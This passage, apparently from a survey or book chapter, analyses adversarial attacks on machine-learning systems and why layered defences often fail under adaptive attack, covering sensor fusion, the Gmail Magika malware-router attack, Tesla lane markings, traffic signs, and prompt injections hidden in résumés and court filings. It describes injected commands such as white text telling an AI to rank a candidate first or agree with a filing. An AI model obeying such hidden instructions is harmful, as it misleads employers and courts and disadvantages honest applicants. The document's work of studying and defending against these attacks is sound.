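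*Sensor fusion* combines readings from different instruments. As a defence, it depends on the assumption that an attacker can't corrupt all of them at once. For example, a sticker on an object changes the colours that a camera records but not the shape that lidar measures.

*Input cleaning* alters every input before the model receives it. It relies on the alteration destroying what the attack depends on while keeping what the model needs. In theory this can work perfectly, as rounding did in Nakkiran's first example.

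A *detector* is meant to reject manipulated inputs, not classify them correctly. Detectors rely on manipulated inputs differing from honest ones in some way that the attacker can't hide. They also reject some honest inputs by mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest applicants, three such detectors with independent errors would together flag about 14 per cent.

### What a fixed attack leaves out

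The easiest way to test an added component is to take inputs that fool the unprotected model and count how many still fool the protected one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls instead for an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may redesign the attack.

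A defence can appear much more effective against an attack that ignores it than against an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined a layer called Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, the network was 42.5 per cent accurate under attack without the layer. With it, accuracy was 63.4 per cent against an attack that ignored the layer, an apparent gain of about 21 points. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 43.9 per cent, so the real gain was at most 1.4 points.

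A fixed attack produces one altered image for each original, out of the vast number that the budget allows. The added layer looks effective if it stops that one image from working. An adaptive attacker searches for an image that still works with the layer in place. The fixed test measures only how often images made without regard to the layer get past it, so it can understate how often an attacker who knows about the layer would succeed.

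Even a test with several attacks can overstate a model's robustness if the tester averages over the images before picking the strongest attack. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the model is 50 per cent accurate against each attack, but 0 per cent accurate against an attacker who can try both. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends counting the most successful attack on each image.

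An attack can also fail because the tester gave up too soon. One ensemble's designers reported 48.4 per cent accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues left the ensemble unchanged and strengthened the attack. Tripling the size of its steps cut accuracy to 26 per cent, running it for longer cut it to 10 per cent, and repeating it from new starting points cut it to 7 per cent. They then added a different kind of attack, and after a few repetitions accuracy was zero.

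### Ensembles, cleaning and detectors under adaptive attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge and measured the overall length of the change the attacker had to make to an image.

One defence, feature squeezing, combined cleaning with detection. It ran the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flagged the image if the answers differed too much. Its designers had reported 99.74 per cent detection accuracy on handwritten digits against fixed attacks. The adaptive attack beat it on every image, though it needed larger changes, with an average length of 4.76 compared with 1.38 for an unprotected classifier. Reducing the colours alone had raised that average to 3.86, so combining the parts added only 23 per cent.

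A second defence used a general digit classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on some of the digits. The attacker had to make all the relevant classifiers output the same wrong digit. The attack succeeded on every image, with changes 81 per cent larger than those needed to fool an ordinary classifier.

The third test combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and rejected a photograph if any of them flagged it. The change an attacker had to make grew by about 60 per cent, from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of 0.18 is about 0.003 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so a person still could not see the change.

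The detectors also shared many failures. Images made to beat either of two trained detectors got past the third, a statistical test, more than 90 per cent of the time. Images made to beat the statistical test got past the other two only 18 and 21 per cent of the time. Each of these attacks targeted a single detector, but a search aimed at all three still found images that beat them together. Layers that fail on mostly different inputs in a fixed test can therefore still share enough weak points for an attacker to find and exploit.

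By 2020 most designers of defences were running adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been through such a test, and found stronger attacks on every one. These are five of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Added component | Accuracy in earlier test | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Classifiers that each learn a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | Under 5% |
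| Ensemble Diversity | Several networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Random removal of pixels, then reconstruction | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | The same cleaning step | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | A detector for each class | 30% | 11% |

The attacker's budget was smaller for Ensemble Diversity than for the others, so the rows aren't a ranking.

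ME-Net's added cleaning step probably made the system easier to fool. With adversarial training, ME-Net scored 32 per cent, while the same type of network scored over 40 per cent when adversarially trained without the cleaning step. Tramèr and colleagues think the step weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

Designers also misjudged their own complicated defences. The error-correcting ensemble combined its classifiers' outputs in a way that caused numerical problems. These made gradient attacks fail, and the designers mistook the failures for robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the faulty steps, the usual attacks worked. They found that a complex defence often depends on one or two parts, and that an attack can be much simpler than the defence it breaks. This case fits Schneier's claim that complexity makes a system harder to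 secure, because the complexity confused the defender more than the attacker.

These results do not rule out that ensembles or cleaning can work. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness, and ME-Net kept 15 per cent accuracy even without adversarial training. But to show that an added layer helps, a defender has to compare the system with and without it, under an attack designed for each.

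### One object that hides from camera and lidar

A camera and a lidar are more plausibly independent than the similar networks in an ensemble, because they measure different physical things. Earlier attacks had used stickers against cameras or lasers against lidar, and no one had shown a single method that worked on both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did so by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. They started with ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and searched for small changes of shape that would make a system combining both sensors miss the object.

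The attacker had complete knowledge of the fusion software. The altered objects went undetected more than 91 per cent of the time when tested against the software in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. The tests were based on 100 recorded road scenes for each of three types of object. Objects designed for one fusion method also worked on another about 75 per cent of the time, so an attacker might not need the exact software.

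The researchers then 3D-printed the objects. A lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, neither sensor detected an object at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 randomly chosen positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The researchers did not drive a full-sized car with both sensors at the object, so the physical evidence is stronger for the separate parts of the attack than for the attack as a whole.

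Cao and colleagues note that if one sensor remains unaffected, some fusion rule could always use it to correct the result. The rule would still need a way to identify that sensor, and making one kind of forced error harder to cause makes the other easier. For example, a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle is harder to trick into a crash but easier to trick into stopping when nothing is there.

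Later research has extended the attack to more sensors but has seldom tested fusion in use. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only six that attacked the fusion stage. One study they describe, by Zhu and colleagues, used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed defences involving several sensors, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues conclude that redundancy has become a target, but they demonstrated their own attack, which combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals, only in simulation. Fusion probably stops many attacks on a single sensor but offers much less protection when one physical change affects all the sensors.

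### Defences for language models

Defences for language models have repeated the history of image defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, observes that developers generally designed and tested the standard protections against a fixed set of handwritten injections. These protections include *spotlighting*, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it, and *self-reflection*, in which a model checks its own response.

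*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-workers, 2025) describes attacks on 12 recent defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks in none. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with considerable resources, so the 90 per cent figure does not predict how often an ordinary applicant would succeed.

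*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a separate evaluation in which all eight defences against injected text failed more than half the time. The paper concludes that strengthening a single detector brings diminishing returns, and proposes combining detectors that rely on different mechanisms. An attacker would then have to get the same text past all of them, which the paper calls strictly harder than beating an improved version of one detector. Adding a check that the attacker must also pass can't make the attack easier if everything else stays the same, but two checks aren't necessarily harder to pass than one improved check. The three detectors in He and colleagues' study also used different methods.

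The paper's more useful suggestion is to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. A program that records the source of each sentence could stop the scoring model from treating a line in the cashier's file as the employer's note, however convincingly the cashier words it. The paper's other example, disagreement between models, looks weaker, because in the public competition many injections that worked against the most resistant model also worked against the others.

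For altered images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. Adversarial training holds up under adaptive tests but protects poorly against kinds of change it didn't cover. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, has a provable guarantee, but the changes it provably withstands are typically smaller than ones people can't see. Running the model many times also takes a lot of computation.

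### What defences cost one another

An operator who wants protection against several threats has to run several defences together. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing such combinations. They surveyed 35 published defences but could include only 11, mainly because the others had no public code, no longer ran or didn't handle images. They tested more than 700 combinations of those 11 on CIFAR-10, using a small network, ResNet-20.

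They compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier findings and judged eight to conflict, meaning that at least one measure of performance got noticeably worse. Adversarial training conflicted with all five of its partners, including watermarks, which let owners prove that a model is theirs, and differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about its training data. Most of these conflicts wouldn't directly cause forced errors, but they mean that adding a defence can worsen performance more than a test of that defence alone suggests.

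Defences against adversarial inputs and against tampered training data could conflict or help each other, depending on when the developer applied them. Adversarial training conflicted with a defence that repaired the finished model after someone had tampered with its training data. When the developer removed suspicious examples before training, both protections improved by more than 5 per cent. Two robustness defences, one used during training and one afterwards, also worked better together than either alone. But adding the post-training defence to a larger set that included a watermark and two defences against bad training data lowered robustness.

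These tests do not include an adaptive attacker, one who studies the combined defences and designs an attack against them. Sharma and colleagues keep each defence's original assumptions about its attacker, and assume that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack. Similar results have shrunk under adaptive attack before, so the gain from using two robustness defences may shrink too.

### Raising the attacker's cost

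Defenders can reply that they don't need a guarantee. Adaptive tests usually give the attacker full knowledge and plenty of time, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the possibility that defences broken under those conditions still work against someone who knows less. A layer is also worth having if it makes attacks unprofitable. Suppose a manipulated application costs £100 to prepare and a success is worth £1,000. At a 20 per cent success rate, the attacker gains £100 on average. If a detector cuts the rate to 8 per cent, he loses £20 on average and has no reason to try, although the detector still misses some attacks.

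This is a good argument for an employer facing applicants who each prepare one file. It is weaker when a business sells the same method to a thousand applicants, because preparation then costs 10p a file and even the 8 per cent rate is very profitable. The employer would have to change the defence often enough to make the business repeat its work, or keep the business from finding out what works.

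In *Adversarial Markov Games*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied defences against black-box attackers, who see only a system's decisions. These attackers have to send many queries, which tend to resemble one another. A system that stores earlier queries can detect this pattern and then refuse to answer or give misleading answers. They argue that such defences are a necessary addition to adversarial training, which leaves models open to patient attackers of this kind. They also found that attackers who adjusted their queries to the system's responses could get past the defence, so they made the defence adjust as well.

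Refusals can help the attacker. One such defence, Blacklight, rejected queries that looked too similar to earlier ones, and other researchers beat it by treating each rejection as a signal to vary their queries more. An employer who adds a detector reveals less to attackers by quietly sending flagged files to a recruiter than by telling applicants at once that their files failed the check.

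## Attacks tested on deployed systems

Gmail checks attachments for malware in three steps. A fast scan first looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If it finds none, other programs identify the file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program, and route it to a specialist scanner. That scanner then looks for the malware that tends to hide in that type of file. The specialist scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so the routing step determines which of them a file has to get past.

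In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, most of them at Google, attacked the routing step with Gmail's permission. They targeted Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes, taken equally from the beginning, middle and end. Google had added Magika because the older tools, which apply fixed rules, missed too much. By Google's figures, Magika raised the accuracy of file identification by 12 per cent, sent 11 per cent more files to specialist document scanners and left only 3 per cent of files unidentified. This was a clear improvement for ordinary malware, but Magika's developers had not designed it to resist manipulation. They said so publicly and invited people to look for adversarial examples.

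A weak model is riskier as a router than as an extra scanner, because the router chooses which scanner examines the file. An attacker who fools the router may avoid the scanner that would have detected the attack.

Google had also published Magika, including the parameters that Gmail was using at the time, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. They used gradients to find the bytes that most affected the model's output. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90 per cent of files, if the files didn't have to keep working. Malware that no longer opens is useless, so the researchers then changed only bytes that have no effect on what a file does, such as comments. With that restriction, 13 bytes were enough for 90 per cent of files in seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and larger changes worked on every file. Thirteen bytes is about 0.8 per cent of what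 Magika reads, though a much smaller share of a file of several megabytes.

### From a misrouted file to a delivered one

The 90 per cent figure refers to misrouted files, not delivered malware. The files came from Magika's general test set. The only files for which the researchers confirmed that malicious behaviour survived the changes were those in their demonstration on Gmail itself.

That demonstration used a single PDF, and the researchers had to work around Gmail's other checks. Gmail refused any attachment whose name ended in .exe before Magika could examine it, and seemed to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner whatever Magika concluded. The researchers therefore chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs missed, altered it to mislead Magika and the older file-type tools, and removed the extension from its name. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled.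 The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to put the extension back.

One delivered file proves that the whole pipeline could fail, but doesn't show how often it would. The researchers had also picked a file that was unusually hard to detect. They had more trouble with a simple rule about file names than with the neural network, even though anyone can rename a file.

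The study also does not show whether adding Magika made Gmail easier to attack. The researchers did not test the pipeline without it, and people had known for years how to fool the older tools. Magika ran alongside those tools, so the attacker had to fool both. The study does show that, for some file types, Gmail had come to rely for security on Magika, a model built for accuracy.

### How well the fix holds

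Google couldn't withdraw the Magika model it had already published, but it could run a different one in Gmail. The researchers first tried retraining Magika from a new random starting point and keeping the result private. Attacks that changed 10 bytes and were designed on the public model succeeded against the private one 35 per cent of the time, compared with at least 90 per cent against the public one. An attacker can regain much of the lost success rate by training several models and looking for changes that work against all of them.

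Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. Training against 10-byte attacks lowered accuracy on untouched files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15-byte attacks lowered it to below 90. At Gmail's scale, even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of people. In every case, attacks larger than those used in training soon succeeded almost every time.

The defence that Google later adopted in Gmail scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them. It splits them into blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key. Changing one byte then alters several others in a way that an attacker without the key can't predict. Full encryption uses more rounds, which would destroy the patterns that the model needs to recognise a file. A single round reduces accuracy only slightly and adds less than a microsecond per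 file. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who had trained 512 models with his own keys succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, even when he changed 50 bytes.

That is a large improvement, but nothing inherently limits an attacker to 50 bytes. Nobody inspects a file's bytes for oddities, and most common formats leave room to change more than a thousand of the first 2,048. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues accept that the defence can fail when the attacker changes many bytes, even at random, and that attacking the deployed model directly would work better than relying on transfer. They wanted the router to stop being the weakest part of the pipeline, not to stop every attack.

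### Lane markings

Researchers tested attacks on commercial cars several years before the Gmail study. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. In the first, the lab made the system miss a lane line by putting patches around it, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them. The lab concluded that it would be hard to hide a lane from a moving Tesla discreetly, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

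Because the network was so good at detecting lanes, the lab then tested whether it would also detect one that wasn't there. It stuck a few small markers on the ground at a junction. The car, which was steering itself, treated the markers as a continuation of its right-hand lane line and drove towards the lane for oncoming traffic. According to the lab, the car steered only by what its cameras recognised as a lane. Also checking that the lane led the right way could have prevented the error, so in this case the system may have been too simple.

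CERT/CC notes that this demonstration was on a closed road course, and that other researchers got similar results in January 2020 by projecting images onto the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply with its findings. Tesla said the test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. Tesla was in effect counting the driver as part of the system, which is fair for driver assistance, but the test did not measure whether drivers would react in time. The lab had also broken into the car's computer, which let it feed in altered images and read the network's output while it developed the attack, though someone who copied the finished stickers would not need that access.

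The same project also compared a simple component with a complex one more directly. Conventional automatic wipers use an optical sensor that responds to drops on the windscreen, while Tesla used a camera and a neural network. The lab made the wipers run on a dry windscreen by showing the camera a pattern on a television screen. The lab says the conventional sensor doesn't have this weakness, but doesn't report testing one. Tesla pointed out that drivers don't encounter televisions in front of their windscreens and can always control the wipers by hand.

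### Traffic signs on four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. This result doesn't show how common the weakness is, which Wang, Xie and colleagues set out to measure on four models from popular brands.

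The researchers tested three published methods of using printed stickers to hide a sign from a car, known as RP₂, SIB and FTE. Carmakers don't publish their models, so the researchers designed the stickers on two public models and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made ten tests for each method. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times. They counted an attack as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

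| Method | Success on unfamiliar laboratory models, as first published | Successful tests on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The average success rate fell from 51.6 per cent in the laboratory to 6.7 per cent on the cars. The laboratory results also didn't predict which method would do best. FTE had by far the highest published rate, and its designers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every test here. The only two successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, where the attacks worked on all three runs. That car was therefore easier to fool with stop signs than the laboratory models had been, but it recognised every altered speed-limit sign. Most of the commercial systems resisted every attack.

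Wang, Xie and colleagues think a major reason for the low success rate is the memory they found in three of the four cars, which keeps a sign once the car has registered it. Their calculations support this. On six laboratory models that the attacks had not targeted, the stickers hid a stop sign in 39 per cent of video frames on average. After the researchers allowed for a memory, the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 13 per cent, much closer to the result on the cars.

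The results for individual cars fit the explanation less well. The one car without a memory resisted all six attacks on it, so something else must have protected it, perhaps its model or its training data. The one car that failed had a memory. The tests covered only four cars, which differ in many ways, so they can't separate the effect of the memory from that of the model.

The low test speed also made the sign harder to hide. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour in an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover that distance at 5 miles per hour, but less than four at 30. Suppose a car with a memory tries to register the sign once a second, and a sticker gives each try a 90 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The sticker would then hide the sign for the whole approach about 10 per cent of the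 time at 5 miles per hour and about 66 per cent of the time at 30. Attacks on cars with a memory might therefore succeed more often in normal traffic than they did in the car park.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted each brand's entire sales as sales of the one model they tested. Their tests on cars also covered only attacks that hide a sign. For the version of the SIB attack that fakes a sign, they calculated a 64 per cent success rate against unfamiliar laboratory models with a memory added, compared with 12 per cent for the hiding version. The low success rates on commercial cars are therefore no reason to expect faking a sign to fail too.

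### Hiding from military sensors

In a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about attacks meant to hide military equipment. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) imagines the US military searching for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. The researchers judged that many such attacks are impractical, partly because the enemy would need to know a lot about the models, and that simpler deception is often cheaper and more effective.

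Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the desert from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. With full knowledge of three detection models, they designed printed patterns to stop the models from locating the Jeep. When they added patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns disrupted detection at some heights but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture them clearly. Real surveillance can take place from much further away, and they estimate that a pattern might then have to be at least the size of a football field.

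They add that even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would let the model detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video. This assumes the pattern's failures are independent. In practice they would probably cluster, but a tracking program might still need only a few detections.

For radar, the researchers simulated metal reflectors on top of vehicles. These lowered the model's detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the model on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which would draw attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

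The clearest evidence for simple methods came from tests of a program that identifies speakers by their voices. Its accuracy was 82 per cent on untouched Mandarin recordings, 70 per cent after an adversarial attack, 56 per cent after ordinary static was added, and 32 per cent after the sampling rate was reduced. But the comparison puts the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, because it targeted programs that transcribe speech. In tests against a transcription program, the attack could succeed every time if the altered recording reached the program digitally, but it failed when the recording was played into a microphone and sent by radio. A defender could also learn to recognise the traces of static and a lower sampling rate more easily than those of the adversarial attack.

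The study supports RAND's doubts about delivering an attack more than its doubts about attackers' knowledge of the model. The patterns on the Jeep failed at a distance even though their designers knew the models completely. In a separate test on small photographs, an attacker who knew everything about a classifier cut its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent. An attacker who had to guess its design and use their own training data still cut it to 18 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn that a larger model might behave differently, and an attacker without inside knowledge still has to collect data and train a substitute model.

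### When the component is open source

Publishing a model saves attackers from having to find out how it works, but that helps them little if they still can't deliver the attack. An enemy who downloaded the three detection models would have known no more about them than the team with the Jeep did, and the patterns would have blurred at the same height. For traffic signs, Wang, Xie and colleagues also estimated low success rates for two of the three hiding methods, even for attackers with full knowledge. The third would still hide a stop sign almost half the time, so a carmaker that published its model could be taking a real risk.

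Attackers don't face a similar delivery problem with Gmail. They choose every byte of their attachments, and before the fix those bytes reached Magika unchanged. The RAND study left out digital attacks because an enemy would first have to break into a military network, where he could do more harm in other ways. That reasoning doesn't apply to email services, which accept files from strangers, or to résumé screeners, which accept them from applicants.

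An open model also lets attackers test files before sending them. Magika's parameters are published, so an attacker could check on his own computer that a file would be misrouted. Zhang and colleagues expect defenders to notice an attack and retrain the model so that the attack stops working. If attackers tested files privately, Gmail's defenders would have far fewer failed attempts to learn from, although the rest of the pipeline might still catch a misrouted file.

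Secrecy seems to have protected Magika more than it protected RAND's image classifier. Keeping a retrained copy of Magika private cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack to 35 per cent, although the attacker could raise it again with more computation. Both studies recommend keeping part of the system secret. RAND advises protecting a model's parameters and training data first, and Google's defence depends on a secret key, while the public version of Magika remains available.

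That solution may not work for every open model. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar defence on their photographs, shuffling the pixels before giving them to the model, and accuracy fell by 20 per cent. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues suspect that scrambling does little harm to Magika because file types differ so much from one another. They don't know whether it would work on tasks with subtler patterns. Judging a résumé is probably one of those tasks, since a few words can separate a strong application from a weak one.

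The Gmail demonstration only partly supports RAND's preference for simple deception. It relied on an ordinary trick with the file's name, but the researchers argue that misleading the router is easier than the usual work of disguising malware well enough to get past a specialist scanner, and the public model made this easy. They also defend Google's decision to publish Magika, because it lets outside researchers find weaknesses and test defences. They reported the weakness they found, and Google had changed the model in Gmail by the time they published.

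## Manipulation recorded in real use, and surveys of practitioners

Researchers staged the attacks on Gmail and commercial cars, so those tests don't show how often people try such attacks for gain. The largest count of real attempts comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that a program could read but a person couldn't see. About 83,000 had gone through hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The rest came from several providers of applicant-tracking software and dated back to July 2019.

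### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

The main detector first uses fixed rules to pick out text that is smaller than 4 points, almost the same colour as the page, or leaves hardly any mark on it. A language model then classifies each piece as an attempt to manipulate a screener or an accident, such as debris from file conversion. A second, slower detector uses a model to compare the page as a person would see it with the text extracted from the file, and to identify what appears only in the text.

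Both detectors could process 62,029 résumés, and they agreed that 517 contained manipulation. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and confirmed every one. The main detector alone flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 they checked did contain manipulation. The second detector alone flagged 85, of which 41 did. The researchers found no hidden text in a random sample of 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

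Across the whole collection, the main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but about 14 per cent of that detector's alarms were false, which inflates the count. The detector also missed an uncertain number of cases. A sample of 100 unflagged résumés contained no hidden text, but up to 3 per cent of all unflagged résumés could still contain it, which would be more than twice as many as the two detectors found.

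The researchers also report that the practice has become noticeably more common in the past one to two years. In their longer series, the rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell back to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the rate fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 per cent, although the estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew because many more people applied. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

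More than 90 per cent of the manipulated résumés hid lists of skills, descriptions of experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instruction to the model. By the study's percentages, about 140 of the 196,682 files, or 1 in 1,400, contained a hidden command. The researchers think hidden skills work more reliably than hidden commands. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields and matches keywords before any model evaluates it, so it may count a hidden skill but discard a hidden order to hire the applicant.

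A hidden skill doesn't necessarily cause an error, because the claim may be true. The researchers had removed names and contact details from the résumés and didn't establish which hidden claims were false.

Hidden skills are also harder to detect than hidden commands. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were manipulated, two general-purpose detectors that look for explicit commands caught 5 and 7 of the manipulated résumés. A third caught 87, but its precision was so low that it must have flagged more than 9,000 résumés.

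The 1 per cent is a rate of attempts. The study doesn't show whether the hidden text worked, because the résumés came without any record of who was shortlisted and the researchers chose not to test manipulated files on live screeners, partly to avoid harming applicants.

### What a sentence of self-praise can do

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured in the laboratory how added text affects rankings. They wrote ten résumés for an IT support job from one template and had two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, rank them. They then added one sentence to a résumé without adding any qualifications. The sentence was either praise for the candidate or an instruction to rank the candidate first.

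In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places gained and, in brackets, the share of trials in which the candidate moved up.

| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
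| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Stronger, in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| Stronger, in the mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Weaker, in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| Weaker, in the mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

These gains are larger than they look, because a candidate can't rise above first place. Among ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5. DeepSeek came close to that with either sentence. If it normally ranked the five stronger candidates first in the mixed pool, they could gain at most 2 places on average, and the weaker ones 7. With a command, the stronger candidates gained 2.0 places and the weaker ones 6.5, so nearly anyone who gave DeepSeek the command ended up at or near the top.

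Baxi and colleagues conclude that the trick works less well on average when candidates differ in quality. Their figures for places gained support this for praise and for commands to GPT-4o-mini, but not for commands to DeepSeek. Those commands produced an average gain of 4.2 places across stronger and weaker candidates, about the same as when candidates were equal in quality.

The trick also became less effective as more candidates used it. In the pool of equal candidates, the benefit with DeepSeek almost disappeared when eight of the ten used it. This is partly arithmetic, since if all ten add the sentence, their average gain must be zero, however readily the model follows it. A model that follows every such command would therefore appear harmless when nearly all candidates use the trick, even though it would rank the one honest candidate last.

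Real pools are probably closer to the case in which the trick helps an applicant most. If 1 per cent of résumés are manipulated and applicants act independently, about one in 10 pools of ten résumés contains a manipulated one, and only about one in 230 contains more than one. But the two studies can't be combined into a rate of forced errors. Most of the hidden text in real résumés added skills, which Baxi and colleagues deliberately left out. They also tested only one job and one template, and gave the models whole résumés to rank, without first passing them through a parser or keyword filter.

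### Two court cases and a tax fraud

In Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, a labour-court judge fined two lawyers over a petition that contained white text on a white background. The text was an instruction for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged.

Marques's *Prompt injection* says that Galileu, a program that helps Brazilian labour courts draft rulings, found the hidden command. OAB-MT, a branch of the Brazilian bar association, reports that the court found it while examining the case and revealed it by changing the font colour. In both accounts, the court knew about the command before it ruled. The claim partly succeeded, but the defendant had not replied to it, and the command seems best suited to weakening a reply written with AI.

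In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in filings to a Connecticut court in July 2026. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the plaintiff used white 3-point type to tell any AI model to agree with the filing. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that the instructions concerned a motion that had already failed. Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026) reports that the judge noticed unusual white space while reading on paper. It describes his decision of 6 August as apparently the first in the United States to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court.

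The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of whether the court was using AI, and kept hiding messages after the court's warning. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, reports that the judge found the text had not affected any decision, because nobody at the court reviews filings with AI. The judge punished the attempt by withdrawing the plaintiff's permission to file electronically, but let the case continue with paper filings. Printing removes white text, though the plaintiff told 404 Media that pale grey text might survive printing and scanning.

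404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was a single informal test, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

Neither case is an example of a forced decision. Both commands were crude, and Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, warns that a more competent one might go unnoticed. Smith thinks the most likely victim is the opposing lawyer, who may use an AI tool to summarise incoming documents.

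In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris describe a fraud in China that produced wrong decisions. A government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices. Criminals animated stolen photographs of other people with deepfake software so that the faces seemed to respond, and obtained $77 million under the stolen identities.

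### Whether real attackers use gradients

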